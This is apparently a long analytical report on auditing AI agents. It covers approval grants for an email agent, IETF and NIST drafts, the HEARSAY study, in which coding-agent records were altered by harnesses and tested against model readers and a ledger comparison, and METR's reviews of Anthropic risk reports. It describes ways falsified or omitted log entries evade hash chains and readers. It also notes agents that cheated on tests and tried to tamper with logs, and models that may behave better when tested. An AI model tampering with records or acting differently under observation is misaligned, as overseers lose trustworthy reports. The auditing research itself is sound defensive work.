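The click logged for tx-23 and the grant behind tx-19 are evidence of different things, and neither is good evidence of what Alvarez understood.

| | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click in the agent's interface | The interface recorded a confirmation under Alvarez's account | Whether Alvarez saw the real recipient and attachment |
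| Grant from the authorisation server | A signed-in person approved this recipient and this exact file before sending | Whether that person had read the file or recognised the address |
| What Alvarez understood | Neither record can establish it | Whether the approval was a considered decision |

The agent controls both the chat window and the log entry for the click. It could display "Send the summary to our outside lawyer?" and then send a different file to a newspaper. A grant protects against this if the authorisation server shows the person the true details and the gateway compares them with the email. Zhao recommends that the gateway make this comparison before delivery, which would turn the grant from a record into a control and would have stopped tx-23.

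The gateway can identify a file exactly by its hash, but a person can't tell from the hash what the file contains. If Alvarez sees only "41ab…07", the grant could be technically perfect without Alvarez knowing what is in the attachment. The approval screen should therefore show the document itself, and the server should calculate the hash from the document it displays.

Alvarez could still approve without reading. The four seconds between approval and delivery of tx-19 measure how fast the software worked after the approval, so they don't show how long Alvarez looked beforehand. Inserting known errors, as an auditor could do with payment approvals, would give better evidence of whether approvers pay attention. That test would show how careful approvers usually are, but it couldn't establish what one of them was thinking on 4 March.

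One alternative is to have a person approve each email separately. Zhao argues that a stream of separate requests may encourage automation bias, whereas an auditor can still check a grant for a limited batch. The concern is plausible, since an approver who faces fifty requests a day may stop reading them. But someone who approves fifty documents at once may also read only the first three, and Zhao gives no evidence about which approach works better.

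### The drafts on records for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, is working on the technical side of these problems. In September 2026, one of its working groups published a draft called *AI Identity Management System*, or AIMS, which covers how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. According to Zhao, AIMS makes the same distinction between clicks and grants, stating that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

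AIMS also requires audit records to be tamper-evident and lists seven minimum fields. These include the action the agent requested but not its details, such as the recipient of an email. An entry that amounts to "send email, allowed" could therefore meet the minimum but would be useless for testing P-7. OWASP, a software-security organisation, asks for those details in its 2026 list of risks for agents. AIMS leaves each organisation to write its own policy and criteria for compliance. That is reasonable for an internet standard, but it means a firm can follow AIMS in full and still have no auditable claim.

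A separate proposal concentrates on who writes the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, suggest that the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own part of an event. A shared identifier would link four types of record:

- interaction records, such as a user's request or approval
- action records, made where the action took effect
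- delegation records, showing who passed authority to whom
- authorisation transition records, showing when permissions began, changed or ended

An auditor of an invoice agent could trace a payment from the manager's instruction, through the agent's permission, to the bank's record of the transfer. Kuehlewind and Birkholz note that ordinary logs often capture only the last step. They also argue that an agent's own recordings can be useful but aren't enough to give outsiders a record that nobody can later deny.

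The proposal includes two optional protections. Attestation gives evidence of what software was running when it produced a record, and a transparency log shows that a record existed at a certain time and that nobody has replaced it since. Neither reveals an action that nobody recorded. Kuehlewind and Birkholz allow the agent's own host to act as the recorder and suggest registering records in a transparency log as one way to reduce the risk of collusion. By Zhao's argument, registration would not expose omissions. The outside service's own record is the more valuable part of the design because it would expose them.

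Neither of the two IETF documents creates a legal duty. AIMS belongs to a working group, while the other is an individual proposal. The proposal expires on 19 November 2026, because such drafts last at most six months unless someone updates them.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released two related drafts in the summer of 2026. NIST AI 300-1 offers templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets but leaves whole systems to future work. The templates have no field for an email agent's approval step because that step is part of the system around the model. A firm could publish a completed template for its model without mentioning that the software lets the model email anyone. Zhao has suggested that NIST add a question to the templates about what decides whether an action proposed by a model takes effect.

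NIST AI 200-2, on evaluating AI systems, warns that benchmarks often measure stand-ins for what people care about. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark the same researchers built to test whether a method can spot agents whose settings give them more permissions than they need. Across 1,187 configurations, a set of five rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by flagging every configuration.

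The results also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source. On the source with the highest score, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored a perfect 1.000, so the test there partly measured how someone had assembled the data. If a firm advertised only the overall score, a buyer could read it easily but would learn little about how well the rules would work on the buyer's own agents.

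### Cost, privacy and vague claims

An independent record costs money. A firm needs a component that every relevant action passes through, someone outside the agent's team to run it, and software to compare the logs. Email is an easier case because many firms already have a mail gateway. Suppose the software matches 99% of a month's 2,000 emails to their grants, leaving 20 for a person to look into. At fifteen minutes each, that takes five hours. An agent that uses thirty different tools may need many such comparisons, and for some tools no second record will exist. Zhao does not estimate the costs but recommends a second writer only for classes of action with serious consequences. That limit seems sensible, provided the agent's own team does not decide which actions are serious.

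Privacy is a more awkward objection, since the best evidence about emails is another list of who wrote to whom. Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, and that the firm limit who can access them and how long it keeps them. For P-7, the gateway can store the attachment's hash instead of the attachment, but anyone who already has the document can calculate its hash and find out whether the firm sent it. The recipient's address is often personal data too. A firm may have to delete these records before an annual audit, so quarterly audits could be better for sensitive subjects.

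Some claims are too vague to check against any log, such as "Our agent is safe", which specifies no policy, actions or period. "The agent discloses no identifying information" is more specific, but an auditor cannot check it just by matching log fields, because someone has to read the emails and decide whether a description identifies a person. The auditor could ask trained reviewers to judge a sample of emails and publish how often they disagreed. The result would be an estimate rather than one of Zhao's three verdicts.

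A firm can make a claim precise by making it trivial, which seems more worrying to me than vagueness would be to an auditor.

If P-7 allowed a grant to cover "any recipient", one approval on 1 March would make every email that month comply, and the auditor would have to return "supported". Holznagel similarly criticised DSA auditors for accepting platforms' own definitions of what the law required. Agreeing on the decision rule in advance does not prevent this problem. The auditor also has to ask whether the policy is a suitable test of what readers care about, and refuse the engagement if it is not.

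Nobody has yet shown that the method improves audits. Zhao ran no agent and did not test the method on auditors, but outlines a test. Researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole logs and re-sign the shortened versions. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations, and time each check. They should separately count how often auditors wrongly return "supported", since a firm with something to hide would benefit most from that mistake. A comparison group with the same records but no worksheet would show whether agreeing on the claim first makes any difference.

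## Altered agent records: which readers and checks notice

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) have already run a test related to the one Zhao outlined. In *HEARSAY*, they altered the records of AI coding agents and measured whether AI models, people and a mechanical comparison detected the changes. They call a record hearsay, after the courtroom rule, if nothing supports it except the software that wrote it. Tampering is a practical concern, since Greenblatt (2026) reports that OpenAI agents cheating on a test in July 2026 tried to tamper with logs.

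### Sixteen frameworks and one hash chain

Dai and colleagues first surveyed the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept a log to which the software only adds entries, and the other thirteen had no such log. One of the three logs had a checksum, but the software that wrote the log also computed the checksum.

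An AI model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the last. People checked some of the survey's other judgements but none of these. The survey also leaves out closed-source products such as Claude Code. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, similarly found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had any protection against undetected changes.

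A hash chain did not detect false records written by the agent's own harness. The researchers added one to the record of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness falsify the record during 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a statement, which the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as Zhao's proof about completeness predicts for the omissions.

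### How the test worked

Five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, such as a "dry run" option that changes data when it should only simulate the change. The other six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of bugs in real software. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, which gave 140 runs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers later repeated the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the 84 runs from three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5.

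Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then served as readers of the records. Each saw one run at a time and had to work out what the agent did, which software fault it was dealing with, and whether anyone had altered the record, quoting the passages it relied on. The researchers also gave them two files with each record, containing the failing test's output from before the run and the code changes at the end.

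The researchers copied 115 of the records and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked it 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and readers would probably notice clumsy ones more often.

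Thirty-three volunteers also completed parts of the test. The researchers knew them from their own institution and thanked them with a drink, so the volunteers' results are a poor guide to how experienced auditors would do.

### Detail helped readers find the fault

The model readers named the fault far more often when they had the record. The table shows the percentage of runs in which they named it.

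| Material | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| The researchers' two files alone | 64% | Not tested | 39% |
| The harness's record and the two files | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| A recording made outside the harness and the two files | 86% | 70% | 73% |

The final code is a low baseline, and the two short files alone closed most of the gap for Claude. Adding the record to those files still improved Claude's result by 27 percentage points. Five volunteers read one run for each task, and their majority vote named the fault in 11 of the 14.

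Three AI models graded the readers' answers, and an answer counted as correct if at least two accepted it. Claude would have scored 72% with the record if only the strictest grader had counted. Readers did much better with the record than with the final code by each grader's marks.

The outside recording in the last row listed the programs that ran, the files that changed, and what the harness printed on the screen. Readers diagnosed faults almost as well from it as from the harness's own record. This is encouraging for auditors, because a company can keep an outside recording without losing much diagnostic value.

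### Readers overrated their evidence

The researchers also examined the evidence each answer relied on. They counted a quoted passage as corroboration if it was anything other than the agent's own words. An agent's statement that "All checks pass" does not count, but the test program's output does. This standard is lenient because the harness saved that output and could have changed it.

A fixed rule labelled each quotation by who had written it, and the readers labelled their own quotations too.

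| Reader | Corroborated, according to the reader | Corroborated, according to the rule | Difference | Written outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 87% | 69% | 18 points | 22% |
| Gemini | 96% | 41% | 55 points | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 94% | 48% | 46 points | 16% |

The material did not contain 4% of Claude's quotations, 7% of Gemini's and 15% of DeepSeek's. Five volunteers checked 100 quotations and agreed with the rule on 82. They could not find the passage for ten of the others and thought the rule was too lenient on seven, so it probably does not overstate the problem. The researchers had predicted that Claude would overrate its evidence by at least 10 points on the GPT-5.5 runs, and the difference was 30 points.

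The readers usually identified the fault correctly but often misjudged how well they could justify the answer. An auditor who uses a model reader should therefore not rely on its statement that several sources agree. Instead, software can label each quotation with the name of its writer, as the researchers' rule did.

### Who noticed an alteration

Twenty of the volunteers judged the altered copies and the originals. Three people read each one, and the majority decided the verdict. Nobody saw both versions of the same record.

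| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 49% | 20% |
| Volunteers | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught 85% of the alterations, more than Claude, largely because it was more likely to call any record altered. The gap between the two columns is about 43 points for both models.

Flagging records so readily would produce many false alarms in an audit. Suppose a company has 1,000 records and someone has altered 20 of them. At these rates, Gemini would flag about 17 of the 20 along with 409 unaltered records, so 4% of its flags would be right. Claude would flag about 10 of the 20 and 51 unaltered records. An auditor could follow up Claude's 61 flags in a few days, but would miss half of the alterations.

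*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an extreme example of a misleading detection rate. An AI judge saw only a request to a simulated support desk and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs containing four types of fault, but it could not have detected the faults because the replies were identical to those in fault-free runs. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of the trace, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. More detail helped there because the trace was accurate and contained the evidence.

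Some of Gemini's false alarms may have come from how the researchers shortened long records. They replaced repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points. A company that shortens its logs for an auditor could raise the same suspicion, so it should state what it removed and keep the original logs.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. In a separate test, the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's 28 false records and a set of its honest ones were faithful.

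| Type of record | Claude called it unfaithful | DeepSeek called it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False statement added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could reliably tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Claude flagged the added statement every time, probably because the statement described a test run whose output was not in the record. DeepSeek's 11 of 14 is weak evidence of detection, since it flagged honest records just as often.

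Claude's success also depended on what it was asked. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. An auditor who wants a model reader to look for inconsistencies has to ask for that, because a model asked only for a summary may just repeat them.

### Why a second log hardly helped the readers

The researchers kept another log of every run, called the ledger. A program outside the harness recorded each request to the model and each reply, the programs that started, and the files that changed. When the model readers had both the ledger and the harness's record, the share of faults they named changed by at most two percentage points on the original runs. On the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude's share fell by six percentage points.

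One reason is that the readers could usually name the fault from the record alone, and the ledger mostly repeated the same events. They also made little use of the ledger. It supplied 16% of Claude's quotations, 8% of Gemini's and 7% of DeepSeek's, and most of those were the agent's own words. The ledger proves that the model wrote "the tests pass", but only the test program's result shows whether they did.

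The researchers did not ask readers with both logs to find alterations. The detection rates above come from readers who had only the harness's record and the two short files, so those rates do not show that software is better than a model reader at comparing two logs. A model given both logs and clear instructions to match them entry by entry might do well. The study does show that readers do not use a second log as a check just because they have it.

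### Comparing the two logs

The mechanical check splits the harness's record into entries, such as one statement by the agent or one tool's output, and looks for each one in the ledger. It then looks for each ledger entry in the record. An entry found only in the record may have been invented or rewritten, while one found only in the ledger was omitted from the record.

For example, one of aider's false records ends with the statement that every test passed. The software searches the ledger for that text, finds the model's real reply but nothing after it, and reports the statement as unsupported. It does not need to assess whether the statement is plausible or interpret what it means.

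The second direction exposed a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. In one run the model sent three together:

| Event | In the ledger | In SWE-agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends three tool calls | Yes | No |
| SWE-agent refuses them and asks for one | Yes | No |
| The model sends one tool call | Yes | Yes |

Nothing in SWE-agent's record is false, but the record is incomplete, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that. Across its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records lacked 37 of the 412 tool calls that the model sent. SWE-agent had refused most of the missing calls, so the gap matters less for a claim about what the agent did. But if a company claims that its agent never attempted a forbidden action, an auditor also needs to see the refused calls.

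The researchers tested the check on several sets of records:

| Records | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aider's deliberately false records | 28 of 28 | Not applicable |
| Claude runs, with the originals available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, later reduced to 1 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with all rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
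| GPT-5.5 runs on the other two harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the DeepSeek runs, the number of false alarms depended on whether researchers wrote the software's exemptions before or after seeing the records. The software needs exemptions because some genuine text in a harness's record never passes between the harness and the model, so it has no match in the ledger. With the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, the software wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these alarms concerned the last tool output of a run, which a harness does not send back to the model. The researchers reduced the number to one by adding exemptions after they had seen the records.

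The GPT-5.5 runs are the fairest test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those runs began, and an auditor cannot tune the rules to the records under audit either. To check that the rules were not too lax to flag anything, the researchers also compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task. The software flagged all 199.

The search for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms in 84 unaltered records, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5% at 95% confidence. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the same records, all because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. The researchers do not count these flags as errors because the gaps were real, but an auditor would still have to explain 15 exceptions that did not involve tampering.

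The 52 of 56 in the last row also needs a qualification, because the researchers changed how the scoring script read the file from one harness, opencode, after seeing the result. The preregistered version could not properly read opencode's format and would have given a total of 47.

Exemptions also let some alterations go undetected, including one of the two missed in the fairest test. The researchers gave an AI model the rules and asked it to get around them. It found one gap, but after a small repair all 50 of its further attempts failed. Alterations by someone who knows the rules are therefore harder to catch than random ones, and an auditor should not assume that the repaired rules have no other gaps.

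### When both logs contain the same falsehood

Two logs can agree because both contain the same false information. In 14 further runs, the researchers set up a harness to report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the harness's own record. The ledger of messages also contained the false result, because the harness had sent it to the model. Comparing the ledger with the harness's record would therefore not reveal that the test had failed.

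The other part of the ledger recorded how each program ended, which differs between failed and successful tests. Checking this record exposed the lie in all 11 runs that had a failed test to misreport, and raised no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

The agent fixed the fault in 12 of the 14 runs anyway. In the two where the fault remained, Claude correctly reported this when it had only the harness's record, but reported the fault as fixed when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few for a general conclusion, but they illustrate the danger that a second log can make a false statement look corroborated.

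### Who keeps the second log

The researchers ran the agents and kept the ledger themselves, and they assume that whoever does both is honest. If a company under audit kept the ledger, the ledger would not be an independent record.

The company that supplies the AI model may hold a better record. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the fairest test, the researchers retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. On the two harnesses they added later, the supplier returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. An auditor who arrives months later would also depend on how long the supplier keeps its copies. The copies contain only messages, so they could not have exposed the misreported tests.

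*HANSARD* (2026) proposes another safeguard, in which recorders outside the agent give each entry a number so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. This works only for the channels that the recorders cover.

The ledger takes few resources to run. It added about a millisecond to each call to the model, and the researchers' version took up 2.8 times as much storage as the records it checked. Each type of record also needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code. A company might spend far more on following up differences between the ledger and the records than on the ledger itself, especially with agents that work for hours or days. No test run lasted more than seven minutes. Harnesses have more need to shorten or summarise their history in long runs, and even in these tests, one harness shortened long files in 6 of 28 unaltered records, which the software reported as omissions. The study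 covered only programming.

### Accurate records that do not answer the question

An unaltered record may still lack information an auditor needs. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether agent records show details such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. For instance, if an agent deletes a customer's files, its trace may show the exact command and time but not whether anyone had allowed the deletion.

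Solozobov built 64 artificial cases from eight types of record. Eight cases were complete, and 56 lacked some of the evidence or contained contradictions. Solozobov then tested very simple rules for deciding whether each record was sufficient. A rule that accepted any case with a trace was wrong in 48 cases (75%). One that accepted any case with a ledger entry, such as a signed or hash-chained record, was wrong in 32 (50%). Two stricter rules, one requiring a full set of documents and the other checking the record's internal validity, accepted only the eight complete cases.

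The percentages are a poor guide to real companies because Solozobov chose how many cases would be incomplete. The rule based on traces accepted 48 of the 56 insufficient records, or 86%. If only one in ten real records were insufficient and the rule accepted the same share of them, it would be wrong about 9% of the time instead of 75%. The stricter rules' perfect scores may not carry over to real records either, because one person designed the cases and a fixed set of rules supplied the correct answers.

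DEMM-Bench still illustrates a mistake that an auditor with a checklist could make. A company could truthfully answer yes to "Do you keep traces?" and "Is the log signed?" while keeping no record of who authorised the deletion.

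## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Developers of advanced AI also make claims that no single log could settle, for instance that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues for such claims in its risk reports. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI developers, though they give it access to and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

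### How a review works

Anthropic writes an argument that the risk is low. METR reads it, usually in a fuller version than the public gets, asks questions and publishes its opinion. For each major claim, METR says whether it agrees, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether Anthropic has explained the evidence clearly. METR can therefore agree with a claim and still object to the argument for it. An auditor giving an ordinary opinion can't do this, because that opinion covers only whether the claim is materially correct.

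In a review like this, the developer chooses which risks to discuss and which evidence to present, and the reviewer mostly looks for weaknesses in the resulting report. In an independent assessment, the evaluator chooses the question, requests data and makes its own estimate. METR began its work at Anthropic with reviews and added an independent assessment in 2026.

### The 2025 pilot

METR's first review covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic argued that these models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report, an internal review of it, and sample data from tests of model behaviour, and had answered METR's questions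 in writing and in calls.

METR also listed the assumptions its judgement depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant capability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers, so for most of the assumptions, readers do not know whether Anthropic confirmed them.

Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction was important because a model under such pressure can learn to leave bad intentions out of the text that overseers read. METR depended on Anthropic to investigate the question honestly.

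METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic had cut those estimates from the public report, and METR considered them, together with some details about Opus 4.1, the only redactions material to its assessment. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

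METR found the redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in place. That confirmation is useful because an unmarked cut in an argument, like a missing entry in a log, is hard for a reader to spot.

### Objections settled in private

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cut five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, but thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little harm.

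Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's verdicts. METR had raised a significant issue about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results from its scans of those tasks and disclosed that one scan had failed on 4% of them, but that people had done a basic check of the tasks it missed. After that, METR downgraded the issue to minor. METR dropped another objection because Anthropic had explained why Opus 4.6 refused safety research requests less often than earlier models did, but that explanation was not made public.

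METR labelled objections it had dropped in this way "resolved by private correspondence". This is more honest than silently deleting them, since readers learn that evidence exists and that METR found it convincing. But outsiders cannot judge whether METR was right to be convinced.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them. METR was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

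### A survey of sixteen employees

METR judged Anthropic's evidence less favorably in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns the danger of AI taking over scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It argued that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that automation in AI research would be an early warning of automation in other fields.

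Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work for them to show what it couldn't do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it.

| | Unlikely (below 50%) | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
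|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic messaged the five people who had not answered "unlikely". Four then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Under Zhao's rule for logs, that response would have been undecidable.

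Anthropic explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but some of the eleven could also have misread the question. The follow-up did not include them, so it could correct mistakes in only one direction. METR added that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think this had happened, although it saw only summaries of the follow-ups.

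The wording caused a bigger problem than the miscount, because "below 50%" was the lowest answer anyone could give. The published result would have been the same whether all 16 people had put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%, and only 0.1% would support the words "very low". METR recommended adding a "below 1%" option or letting people write their own percentage.

METR also thought the survey's framing might have encouraged low answers. Staff read in the title and opening that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in the company's safety policy that requires stricter safeguards. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

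METR rated the small sample as a minor issue. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had clearly said no, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed, by the calculation an auditor uses for payments. A larger survey with the same question would only measure the same vague opinion more precisely. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

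Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without fully replacing researchers. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

### The right conclusion from other evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show this. METR relied instead on its own measurements of the length of software tasks Opus 4.6 can complete, and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared benchmark results, examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR found these helpful but still needed the outside evidence.

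Months of public use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it released the model. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no record of public use, and an evaluator would have to depend much more on evidence like the survey.

METR stated its verdict clearly in the summary, but a reader who looked only at its table of marks could miss it. METR marked the main claim "significant issues" for reasoning, "sufficient" for information and "agree" for the conclusion. It reserves its worst mark, "critical", for issues that make it disagree with the conclusion. Because other evidence led METR to agree, it marked no issue as critical, however little the survey proved. Without that other evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and marked some issues as critical if the answers were inadequate. A separate mark for whether the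 developer's own evidence is enough would make the verdict visible in the table.

The "sufficient" judgment also depended on a correction that Anthropic had not yet published. METR wrote two versions of the review. The original lists the miscounted response as a significant issue, while the updated one omits it because METR expected Anthropic to fix its report. METR recommended that readers use the original.

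This section had no redactions for METR to judge, but Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, internal tracking of research speed and the survey, and published only summaries of them. METR received the survey questions and found that the summaries of the survey and the tracking generally matched what Anthropic had told it. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more than the summaries. The number of redactions in a report therefore does not show how much evidence was withheld.

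### Who controls the published review

Anthropic released another *Risk Report* in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, read only the internal version of that report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. On 5 November METR published a review of the report's section on automated research, along with its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic's power over METR's text varied:

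| METR's publication | What Anthropic could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Check for confidential information | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor issue |
| May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| 20 October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions; METR made small changes after comments |
| Assessment of 5 November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

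A veto affects what readers can infer even if the company never uses it, because they see only the reviews that the company allowed to be published. Anthropic reduced this problem in March and May by letting METR disclose at any time that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if no review was published.

The terms were different for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could not block the report. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave silently at any point before approving the use of their information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

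METR acknowledged that it needs good relations with the companies and that this made it slower to contest redactions. It also said it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Financial auditors face a similar temptation with clients who pay them, but inspectors can read the auditors' files.

### The November estimate

For its own assessment, METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

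| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the same analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval in the second row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row better reflects the uncertainty in the benchmark figure, because METR found that most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The team was not unanimous on the overall estimate, which rested partly on evidence that the public cannot see.

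METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

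Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

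METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because another honest expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's private access exposed a misleading sentence in the public version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

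The public sentence was consistent with 1.97, but also with 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference could matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

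### Private access or public evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies cannot solve this problem just by publishing more, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information. Anthropic gives a similar reason for granting METR employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It cannot publish everything, because some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

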